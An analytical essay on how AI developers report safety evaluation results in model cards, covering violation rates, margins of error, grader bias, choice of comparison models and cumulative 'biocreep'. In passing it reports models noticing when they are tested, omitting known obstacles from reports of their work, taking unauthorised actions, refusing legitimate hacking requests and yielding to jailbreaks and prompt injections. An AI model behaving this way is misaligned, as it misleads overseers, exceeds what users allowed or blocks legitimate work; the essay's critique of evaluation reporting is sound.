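Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 gives rates for both the new model and an earlier one, with a margin of error. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model, also gives both rates. According to *Section 8*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, that model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of requests that break Anthropic's rules. This was 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6's rate of about 99.2%.

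The score fell by only 1.4 points, but the violation rate nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.16%. Readers need the rates to see that a rare failure became much more common but was still rare.

Anthropic also changed the test. It added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split eating disorders from suicide and self-harm, and merged two categories concerning the sexual exploitation of children. A new category can move the overall rate even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed, for instance if the model is unusually likely to discuss drugs. The comparison is therefore much stronger if Anthropic ran both models on the revised test.

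Anthropic relies more on words in the summaries that open its cards. It writes that Claude Opus 5 produced "fewer failed and borderline responses" than Opus 4.8 in a new set of conversations about election integrity. Combining the two grades can hide an increase in one of them. If borderline responses fell from 10% to 4% and failures rose from 1% to 2%, the statement would be true, but many people would consider the new model worse.

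Anthropic also says that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat website, than through its API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. Anthropic gives the model safety instructions before each conversation on the website, but it ran the API tests without any. A business that plans to use the API needs the rate from the API tests, because the better results from the website may not apply to its product.

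### What gets lost in the announcement

A company's card can differ more from its own announcement than from another company's card. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes several improvements over Sol as significant. The table compares some of the overview's claims with the figures in the card.

| Wording in the overview | Measure in the card | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" | Hacking-related attacks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
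| "significantly more robust to prompt injections" | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| "significantly less likely to perform misaligned and potentially destructive actions" | Unauthorised transactions, without OpenAI's policy on asking the user first | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| The same claim | Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

All these results favour Astra, so the overview is right about the direction. But a customer might react very differently to the last two rows. OpenAI supplies the policy by default, so the final row is closer to what users will get, and it shows an improvement of about 3 points instead of 31. For actions that OpenAI classes as destructive, both models scored 0.0% with the policy. Without it, Sol's rate rose to 2.9% and Astra's stayed at 0.0%.

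The figures for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads, come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 0.21% in OpenAI's own test, although both results are described with the word "significantly". OpenAI averaged over single attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying will succeed more often.

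OpenAI published the overview both inside the full card and as a shorter stand-alone page. In both versions, it says that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but only in the card does it then refer readers to the limitations of its evidence, including Astra's tendency to notice when it is being tested. People who read only the shorter page most need that warning, since they won't come across it later.

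OpenAI includes bad news in its summaries, but often without saying how bad it is. At the start of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI admits that the new models are more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, "though absolute rates remain low", but it gives no figure there for those rates. On the same page, it says Sol's safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. That could be a great improvement, but the blocked activity could also include many harmless requests, and OpenAI concedes that the safeguards can inconvenience legitimate users. To judge the tenfold increase, readers would need to know how much harmful activity still gets through and how much harmless activity is blocked.

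OpenAI continues this habit in the card for two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In the highlights that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that both models performed "similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations" but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. It also says that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted what they refuse. Thezvi credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly. He is less reassured by "similarly", because he expects models to get better at recognising tests, which would make the same score a worse sign than before.

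Anthropic's announcements leave out detail too. At the start of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), the company says that the model has "an overall lower rate of undesirable behaviors than Sonnet 4.6". In the card's summary, Anthropic agrees that Sonnet 5 improved on most measures of alignment, but adds three qualifications:

- Sonnet 5 is less well aligned than Anthropic's more capable recent models.
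- It is slightly easier to mislead through harmful instructions from the business deploying it, or by writing the opening of its reply for it.
- In tests of hacking requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also turned down more legitimate ones.

The last point would matter to a security firm choosing between the two Sonnet models, but the firm couldn't learn of the problem from the phrase "overall lower rate". The announcement does link to the card, though, so a careful customer can find the qualifications before buying.

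A claim may be even vaguer by the time it reaches the press. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that its new model did as well as or better than recent versions on most alignment measures. "Most" implies that it did worse on some, but the article doesn't identify them. It does say that the new models are up to 30% faster and that Fable's price fell from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (the units of text the model reads). Giving the old and new violation rates would take no more space than giving the old and new prices.

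Short news reports can include the rates for both models. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber, без участия человека находящую уязвимости*, a Russian-language article about a specialised hacking model, reports that GPT-6 Cyber overstepped its limits in under 1% of test cases, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. Readers can see that the model improved and that it still sometimes oversteps its limits.

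Reporting the rates also makes it harder for a company to benefit from its choice of comparison model. OpenAI published scores, reproduced on OwnYourAI's website, for two versions of GPT-5 Instant, a fast chat model, and for its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant. The table converts these scores into violation rates on two sets of difficult conversations. "Emotional reliance" concerns users who become too emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

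| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 74.9% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 31.2% | 1.4% | 5.5% |

OpenAI described the overall safety of the GPT-5.1 models as "comparable" to that of their predecessors. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant had 84% fewer violations than the August version of GPT-5 Instant but about twice as many as the October version. A company that published only one of these comparisons could make the same model look much better or much worse than its predecessor.

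## What does a published change reveal about the rate behind it?

A change in percentage points sets a minimum for the higher of the two violation rates, but a relative fall sets no minimum for either. Readers can calculate the two rates if they have both the percentage-point change and the relative change for the same result, but not from either change alone.

### The lowest rate that fits

Write p0 for the old model's violation rate on a test, p1 for the new model's, and D for the change:

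D = p1 − p0

A violation rate can't go below 0%, so if it fell by 10 percentage points, the old model's rate was at least 10%, and if it rose by 10 points, the new model's rate is at least 10%.

Google's Gemini cards therefore reveal slightly more than the changes they list. The minimums in this table are calculated from those changes. Google hasn't published the minimums, and they hold only if its scores are violation rates.

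| Card | Test | Change in points | Minimum rate on that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text | −10.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Image | +3.1 | Gemini 3 Pro: 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | +8.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Image | +12.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | −0.4 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Multilingual | +5.4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 5.4% |

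The assumption that the published changes are changes in the failure rate is weakest for Gemini 3 Pro, because Google DeepMind calls those scores "performance". If the −10.4 were a fall in the pass rate, the new model rather than the old one would have a failure rate of at least 10.4%. That is unlikely, since Google says the new model did better on safety.

These minimums are most useful when a model has got worse. The rise of 12.9 points means that Google's grader marked at least one in eight of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers on the image test as violations. A fall reveals much less about the new model. Gemini 3 Pro's change of −10.4 points shows only that its violation rate on the text test was no higher than 89.6%, and a change of zero is compatible with any rate.

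### Relative changes

Write R for the relative change:

R = D / p0

"Half as many violations" doesn't set a minimum for either rate, because any rate above zero can halve. A relative rise limits how high the old rate could have been. If violations tripled, the old rate was at most a third, because the new one can't exceed 100%.

A relative increase occasionally puts a useful limit on the earlier rate, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test on conversations where users had flagged factual errors, the new model's individual claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's. Taken literally, this means that at most 81.3% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct (100 / 1.23), so at least 18.7% were wrong. But if OpenAI meant that false claims fell by 23%, the figure doesn't limit GPT-5.4's rate in this way. OpenAI also writes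 that the new model's responses contain an error only 3% less often, because it makes more claims per response and so has more chances to get one wrong.

A developer who publishes D and R for the same test has in effect published both rates, since

p0 = D / R

If a model card reports a fall of 2 percentage points and the press release gives the same change as a 40% reduction, the old rate was 5% and the new one is 3%. Because of rounding, the reported fall of 2 points could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, which puts the old rate between about 3.7% and 6.3%.

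### How much could be chance?

A test contains only a sample of the prompts that people might write, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Some of any measured change is therefore due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for estimating how much. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, for a rate p measured on n prompts is

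SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If two models answer separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

SE of difference = √(SE0² + SE1²)

Suppose Google uses 10,000 prompts and both models have violation rates of about 5%. The standard error is then 0.22 points for each rate and 0.31 points for the difference between them. A 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.6 points, in each direction.

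On these assumptions, the rise of 0.10 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro's text violations has an interval from −0.5 to +0.7, so the model could be slightly worse than its predecessor, slightly better or the same. Google would need about 365,000 prompts per model to narrow the margin to 0.10 points.

The number of prompts also matters for larger changes. Gemini 3.7 Flash's rise of 1.17 points would be well outside the margin with 10,000 prompts but inside it with 1,000, where the margin is about 1.9 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's multilingual rise of 5.4 points would be hard to attribute to chance even with 1,000 separate prompts, because the margin would be at most 4.4 points, its width when the rates are near 50%.

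However, the prompts in a multilingual test may not be independent. If a developer translates one prompt into ten languages, a model that fails in French will often fail in German too. Miller calculated the effect for MGSM, which has 2,500 maths questions in 250 groups of translations. Adjusting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also lists languages among the groupings that require this adjustment. If Google's multilingual test uses translated prompts, its margin of error is probably wider than the simple formula gives.

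Published margins of error can also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing programs are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting this would widen a margin of 0.6 points to between 1.0 and 1.5 points.

### Testing both models on the same prompts

Developers can reduce the error in the measured change by giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers on each one, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Prompts that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and failures that both models share don't affect the difference in their failure rates. The error therefore depends only on the prompts where one model failed and the other didn't.

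Suppose the old model fails on 500 of 10,000 prompts and the new one on 510, a rise of 0.10 percentage points. If the two models' failures were unrelated, their results would differ on about 960 prompts, and the standard error of the change would be 0.31 points. If they share 450 failures, their results differ on only 110 prompts, and the standard error falls to about 0.10 points, making the comparison three times as precise. Even then, the new model fails on 60 prompts that the old one passed and passes 50 that the old one failed, which is weak evidence that it is worse.

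*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this can help. If the analysis ignores the pairing, two typical models need to differ by about 11 points on a 164-problem programming test for the result to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points. Averaging each model's results over many attempts at every problem reduces it further, to 2 to 4 points. Averaging removes the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck in which problems the test contains.

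If the same methods helped Google's tests as much, the margin of 0.6 points would shrink to between 0.11 and 0.22. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rises of 0.10 and 0.11 points would still be no larger than the margin, but its fall of 0.33 on the image test would count as a real improvement. The methods might help a safety test more or less than a programming test, so outsiders can't know which of these changes are real.

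Paired comparison gives developers a good reason to publish the change themselves. Readers who have only the two rates can't calculate the smaller standard error that pairing gives, because the rates don't show which prompts each model failed. Miller recommends publishing the difference and its standard error alongside the two scores. Google's cards include the difference, which readers could have calculated from the rates, but omit its standard error.

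### The case for reporting changes

Miller writes that a score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly when compared with other models' scores. Another argument for comparing models on safety tests is that some of the grader's mistakes cancel out.

Suppose that the grader catches a share s of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable answers. If the true violation rate is p, the rate that the developer observes is

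observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relationship for tests that count correct answers. Subtracting the old model's observed rate from the new model's gives

observed change = (s − f) × (p1 − p0)

The table shows how grading errors affect the reported change when the true violation rate falls from 4% to 2%. The grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers, except in the last row, where it wrongly flags 7% of the new model's acceptable answers.

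| | Old model | New model | Point change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 4.0% | 2.0% | −2.0 | −50% |
| Observed, same grader errors | 8.4% | 6.7% | −1.7 | −20% |
| Observed, more false positives for the new model | 8.4% | 8.7% | +0.3 | +3% |

In the second row, the observed rate for the new model is more than three times the true rate because most of the flagged answers are acceptable, but the observed point change is only slightly too small. A reader who saw only "−1.7 points" would have a more accurate picture of the improvement than a reader who saw only "6.7%" would have of the failure rate. This is an advantage of Google's format, but it doesn't extend to relative changes, because false positives inflate the old rate and make a 50% fall look like a 20% fall.

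If the grader is equally accurate on both models, the minimums from earlier in this section also apply to the true violation rates. Because s − f in the formula can't be more than 1, such a grader can shrink the true change but can't enlarge it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's true violation rate on the image test would then also be at least 12.9%.

### When the grader treats two models differently

The cancellation works only if s and f are the same for both models. In the last row of the table, the true violation rate has halved, but the new model appears slightly worse. A fall in false positives can also hide a real increase in violations.

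A change in a model's style could be enough to change f. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech and other audio, people rechecked 500 answers that a language model had graded for safety. The grader had wrongly flagged 43 answers and missed 3 violations. In all 43, the tested model clearly refused the request and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. A developer that teaches its model to explain its refusals could therefore raise the observed violation rate without causing more violations. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested safety graders and concluded that they aren't robust to superficial features such as an apology. Google's tone scores suggest that the way Gemini declines requests has changed considerably between some releases.

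OpenAI reported a violation rate of 13.2% for GPT-5.5 on difficult conversations about hate, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. It investigated and found that the higher rate came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. It also warned that false positives in a separate test of deception may affect the two models differently.

Grader errors can reverse a comparison between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which two graders marked answers to biology questions by Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the graders put Qwen 2.5 ahead by 12.7 and 11.5 points. They were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong results looked statistically significant. On maths questions the two models were almost equal, yet the graders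 put Qwen 2.5 ahead by about 4 points. Fiedler tested correctness rather than safety, and the models come from different companies. Successive Gemini models probably resemble each other more, which would make large reversals less likely.

Google said that Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses were nearly all false positives or mild violations. If the grader wrongly flagged the same share of acceptable answers from both models, false positives couldn't explain a rise of 12.9 points, so most of the rise would be real but mild violations. If the grader made more mistakes on the new model, the published change is unreliable too.

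A grader's accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. This matters for Google's combined scores, which cover both violent content and bad medical advice. For example, a grader might catch 90% of violent content but only 50% of bad medical advice. A model that produced ten fewer violent responses and ten more responses with bad medical advice would then appear to improve, even though its total number of violations hadn't changed.

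Developers can correct for these errors if people label a sample of the answers by hand. The labels provide estimates of s and f, and rearranging the earlier formula gives the true rate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets out for failure rates:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

The new model in the last row of the table has an unrounded observed rate of 8.66%, so its true rate is (8.66% − 7%) / (90% − 7%) = 2%. Fiedler warns against estimating s and f on one model's answers and reusing them for another, because the corrected comparison can then be worse than the uncorrected one. Google's reviewers already read flagged answers, which helps to estimate false positives. They would also need to read answers that the grader passed to estimate how many violations it misses.

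### Do rates on difficult prompts mean anything?

Another argument for publishing only changes is that developers test models on difficult prompts, so the rates don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, for example, broke OpenAI's harassment policy in 17.8% of difficult conversations, but OpenAI estimated a rate of about 0.056% for ordinary use.

Publishing only the change doesn't solve this problem, because the change is measured on the same difficult prompts. If the rate in ordinary use was already well below 1%, it can't have fallen by 10 points, even if the rate on the test did. A reader who sees only the change is just as likely to misapply it and has less information to help them notice the mistake.

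The rate also shows whether a test is saturated. If a model already passes 99.9% of a test, its successor can't improve by more than 0.1 percentage points, however much safer it is.

Developers can also estimate everyday rates directly, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the same method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time among kinds of misbehaviour whose real rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

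Outside evaluators generally can't estimate the rate in everyday use, because OpenAI and other developers keep users' conversations private. If that rate is the one that matters, usually only the developer can publish it.

### Volume and severity

Even an accurate everyday rate doesn't show how many failures occur, since that also depends on how much people use the model:

number of failures = violation rate × number of uses

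Suppose an old model fails in 0.02% of 10 million conversations a month, or 2,000 times. Its successor fails in only 0.01%, but people hold 40 million conversations a month with it, so it fails 4,000 times. The developer can truthfully announce "50% fewer violations per conversation" even though the number of failures has doubled. The rate per conversation is what matters to someone deciding whether to use the model, but a helpline that deals with the consequences would care more about the total.

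A single average can also hide changes in individual categories. In GPT-5.5's results on difficult conversations, the harassment violation rate fell from 21.0% to 17.8%, while the extremism rate rose from 0% to 7.5%. The simple average of the eight categories other than hate, whose score was faulty, rose by only 1.1 points. The extremism result may involve just a few conversations, and OpenAI says most of the declines in GPT-5.5's scores weren't statistically significant. But a reader who saw only the average wouldn't know to investigate the extremism result.

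The problem is worse when the serious failures are rare. Imagine that, on a test of 10,000 prompts, an old model gives 500 mildly offensive answers and one set of usable instructions for a weapon. The new model gives 300 mildly offensive answers and ten sets of instructions. The violation rate falls from 5.01% to 3.10%, even though the failures that could get people killed have increased tenfold.

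The test may also be too small to catch such failures. If a model gives no dangerous instructions in 10,000 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the prompts were typical of ordinary use, that rate would mean about 12,000 dangerous answers in 40 million conversations.

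## Can changes be followed across several releases?

Adding up the changes reported in Google's model cards does not reliably measure how much safety results have changed over several releases. Google revises its tests between cards, and the comparison model in one card may not be exactly the model that Google scored for the previous card.

### The Flash line added up

Six cards connect Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows the running total of the changes in violation rates they report, in percentage points, with 2.0 Flash set to zero.

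| Model | Text | Multilingual | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.6 | +1.65 | +10.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.7 | −0.95 | +10.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.35 | −6.40 | +10.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.52 | −6.88 | +10.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.12 | −1.48 | +10.6 |

If the reported changes are taken at face value, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks Google's policies slightly more often than 2.0 Flash in text, slightly less often across several languages, and much more often when answering questions about images. Almost all of the increase for images came with one release, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

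The totals depend heavily on which release the count starts from. From 2.5 Flash onwards, text violations fell by 7.6 points, multilingual violations by 3.0 and image violations by 2.3. Using the same cards, Google could claim that all three measures had improved since June 2025, and a critic could claim that two had got worse since 2.0 Flash.

Chance errors also build up. In the earlier example with 10,000 prompts, each change had a margin of error of 0.6 points. If the same margin applies here and the errors are independent, the margin for a sum of six changes is √6 × 0.6, or about 1.5 points. The text total would be well inside that margin, and the multilingual total would be at its edge.

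### Revised tests and renamed models

In all six cards, Google DeepMind warns that its results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards because it has improved its tests. It says it refines the automated grader and updates the prompts. The warning is sensible, but Google has repeated it in the same words since June 2025 without saying what it changed each time or how much the changes moved the scores. The cards for Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash came out a month apart, and readers can't tell whether Google rebuilt the tests in between or replaced a few prompts.

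Each published change can still be sound if Google ran both models on the revised test, as it presumably did. But readers can't reliably add changes from different tests. If a developer compares model B with model A, revises the test, and then compares model C with model B, the sum of the two changes may not equal the change from A to C on either test.

| Model | Rate on the original test | Rate on the revised test |
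|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 16%, if the developer had run it |
| B | 7% | 15% |
| C | Not run | 17% |

The developer publishes a fall of 3 points for B and a rise of 2 points for C. These add up to a fall of 1 point, so C looks slightly safer than A. On the revised test, however, C is 1 point worse than A. The sum gives the right answer for the revised test only if

change from A to B on the original test = change from A to B on the revised test

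In this example, B improved by 3 points on the original test but would have improved by only 1 on the revised test. That could happen if the developer added new kinds of attack that B's training hadn't covered.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. Google announced the release of an updated Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Continuing to bring you our latest models*. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* dates that version to 25 September 2025, three months after the June card. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3 Flash that December identifies the comparison model only as "Gemini 2.5 Flash", which could mean either version.

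Two versions with the same name can differ considerably. Text violations rose 4.6 points between the April preview and the June release of 2.5 Flash. If the September version reversed that rise and Google used it as the baseline in December, the total change in text violations for the Flash line would be −3.5 points instead of +1.1.

### Linking the results

Google could make much of the series comparable with overlap runs, in which it scores the same model on the old and new versions of a test. It probably has most of the data already. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the new model in August and the comparison model in September, so Google has presumably scored it on both versions. Publishing those two rates would show how much the revision alone had changed the score.

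In the invented example, an overlap run would show B at 7% on the original test and 15% on the revised one, clearly indicating that the test had become much harder. But the developer would also need to run A on the revised test to discover that C was worse than A.

Princeton's *Provider*, a page of results for Google's models on tasks for AI agents, includes an overlap run, in which one model took both the original and the "clean" version of a test set at an airline. Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.8% for accuracy on the original and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1% on the clean version, an apparent gain of 23.3 points. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took both, scored 52.8% on the original and 71.8% on the clean version, so the revision raised its score by 19 points. If the revision would have raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by as much, the real gain from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro was only about 4 points.

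The safety scores for the same test are harder to link. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 on the original version and 3.1 Pro scored 0.97 on the clean version, while 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 on the original and 0.92 on the clean one. If the revision would also have added 0.03 to Gemini 3 Pro's score, that model would have reached 0.99, and 3.1 Pro is slightly less safe than its predecessor. If the revision would have removed the same share of failures as it did for 2.5 Pro, about 27%, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored about 0.97, level with 3.1 Pro. Results from one model aren't enough to tell which assumption is right, so developers should run several models on both versions.

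A fixed reference model would be easier for readers to follow. Google could keep one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and score it beside every new Flash model, using whichever test is current. Each card would then give the total change since 2.5 Flash, with one margin of error instead of several added together. However, a model from 2025 may do badly against attacks devised later, so a new model could beat it easily without being very safe. Google would still need to report the change from the latest predecessor.

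Outsiders can sometimes build a better series of results by repeating their own test across releases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports how often models agree to argue for harmful acts such as mass murder and torture. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 35% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were below 10%.

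Google reported that text violations fell by 10.4 points in the same upgrade, from 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro. Both results could be correct, since Google's test combines six kinds of content and FAR.AI's focuses on one kind of request. But anyone following only Google's figure would have missed the serious decline that FAR.AI reported.

### Choosing the comparison model

A new model looks better when its predecessor did poorly. Google wrote in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Flash "outperforms" 2.5 Flash on safety, and the rates of text and image violations had fallen. But both rates had risen sharply with 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3 Flash reversed only part of those increases. Google was right to publish the comparison, because customers upgrading from 2.5 Flash needed it. But a reader who saw only the December model card wouldn't know about the earlier increases.

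Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), the card for a cheaper model, reports the largest improvement in any of these cards. Image violations fell by 21.7 percentage points compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the older model must have broken the policies in at least 21.7% of its answers on that test. The drop doesn't show whether the new model rarely breaks them or still does so often.

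Google used different comparison models for different parts of that assessment:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the automated tests
- Gemini 2.5 Flash for human red teaming
- Gemini 3.1 Pro for dangerous capabilities

2.5 Flash-Lite is the obvious predecessor by name, but the new model's price is closer to that of 2.5 Flash. The new model costs $0.25 per million input tokens, compared with $0.10 for 2.5 Flash-Lite and $0.30 for 2.5 Flash. A business switching from 2.5 Flash to the new model to save money would want to know whether violations will rise. Google gives no automated result for that comparison, although it includes both older models in the same card's capability table.

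A larger model from the same family can be an easy or a difficult standard, depending on the measure. Small models usually know less about subjects such as weapons, so a small model that reveals no more than a large one hasn't necessarily been trained well. But the large model may be better at recognizing disguised harmful requests, and matching it on that measure would be impressive.

### The two comparison models for Gemini 4 Argon

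Google switches comparison models in the Argon safety report, as thezvi complains. By his account, Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro on child sexual abuse material in the report's summary, but for attacks that hide instructions in other material, it writes that Argon "significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests".

Argon has no single obvious predecessor, so that doesn't prove that Google chose the weaker model for comparison each time. The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that Argon is larger than Google's earlier Pro models and that Google has abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro. That left 3.1 Pro, from February, as the latest Pro model, while the latest Flash model was 3.8 Flash, from September. Either is a reasonable comparison for Argon.

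Whether the charge is fair depends on the comparisons that Google omitted. If Argon did better on sycophancy, thezvi's main example, than the chosen model but worse than the other one, Google's choice hid a decline. If Argon did better than both, the choice didn't change the conclusion. Readers can't tell which is true from the summary's wording, but Google could answer the charge by publishing all three models' scores on every measure.

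### Gradual decline

Developers may be tempted to approve any model that is about as safe as the last one. This rule allows safety to decline a little with every release. If a developer tolerates a rise of t points each time, a line of models that starts with a violation rate of p0 can, after n releases, reach

p0 + n × t

With a tolerance of 1 point, a rate of 5% can rise to 11% after six releases, and every model will have passed.

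A developer can end up tolerating small rises without deciding to. Suppose it worries only about statistically significant rises and uses 1,000 fresh prompts per model for each comparison. It would detect a rise from 5% to 6% only about 16% of the time. If the rate kept rising by one percentage point per release for six releases, there would be a 43% chance that none of the six comparisons showed a significant rise. Comparing the first model directly with the last would almost certainly detect the rise.

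Text violations fell in three successive Flash releases and then changed little, so the cards don't show a steady rise in violations. Unjustified refusals come closer to a steady rise, since they rose in each of the last four cards, by 3.0 points in total. This sum has the same weaknesses as the others, but four rises in a row are a good reason to compare 3.8 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash directly.

### Biocreep in drug trials

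Medical researchers call this kind of decline "biocreep". When a serious disease already has an effective treatment, giving some patients a placebo instead is usually unethical, so a company with a new drug may run a non-inferiority trial. This aims to show that the new drug isn't worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. Doctors may accept a slightly less effective drug if it is easier to take or has milder side effects. But if each new drug becomes the standard for the next, small losses could add up until a new drug doesn't work.

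*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated how often a series of trials would lead to the approval of an ineffective drug. Each run began with a drug that beat a placebo. The outcome it was meant to prevent was 1.5 times as frequent among patients on the placebo as among patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, and each new drug was approved if its trial showed that it kept at least half of the current standard's effect. In most of the simulations, the standard was the approved drug with the best estimated effect. The researchers repeated each scenario 1,000 times and counted the runs in which an ineffective drug was approved, meaning one with a placebo-to-drug ratio of 1.10 or less.

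| Scenario | Runs that approved an ineffective drug, in the worst setting |
|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% |
| That share falls steadily, from 95% to 45% | 16.3% |
| The share falls, and analysts ignore the uncertainty about the standard drug's effect | 48% |

Biocreep was rare when the drugs' effects stayed constant. In seven of the nine settings for that scenario, no more than 1.1% of runs approved an ineffective drug, even with the smallest trials. Larger trials reduced the highest rate from 6.0% to 1.0%. The standard drug's effect tended to rise and fall rather than decline steadily.

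This is partly because Everson-Stewart and Emerson combined each new result with the earlier ones to estimate the drug's effect against the original placebo, and carried the uncertainty forward. Their rule therefore kept a comparison with the starting point, which a rule like "within 1 point of the last model" does not. That comparison still depended on the accuracy of the first trial. In one scenario they examined closely, the runs that went wrong had tended to begin with an overestimate of the first drug's effect.

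The researchers also tried choosing the comparison drug that would make it easiest for a useless drug to pass. This made little difference, partly because nobody in the simulation knew the drugs' true effects. An AI developer has a better chance of gaming the choice, since it can score its new model against several old ones and publish only the most favorable result.

Most of the simulations drew new drugs from a fixed pool, which is unlike AI development. Google builds Gemini 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash, so a weakness in 3.7 can carry over to 3.8. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also simulated drugs whose average effect depended on the current standard. In one setting where new drugs were on average slightly weaker than the standard, an ineffective drug was approved in 23% of runs, compared with none when the pool was fixed. But AI developers try to make each model safer, so new models needn't be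 weaker on average than the ones before them.

Real trials offer some protection, but perhaps not enough. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) simulated 174 real trials 10,000 times each, using their actual margins and sample sizes and assuming that 69% of new treatments were less effective than the standard. In the median trial, a treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being less effective. The result depends heavily on the 69% assumption, and assuming 50% instead lowered the average chance to 36%. Many of the losses could also be too small to matter to a patient.

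Poor trials can make a worse drug look equivalent. According to *Through the looking glass*, a trial that can't distinguish effective drugs from ineffective ones may find no difference between the groups and so appear to show non-inferiority. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%.

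Safety tests share this weakness. If the prompts are too easy or the grader misses most violations, each model will appear as safe as the last. On one set of tasks on the Princeton page, four Gemini models from different releases all scored 1.00 for safety. An insensitive test could also explain the four zeros in Google's image row.

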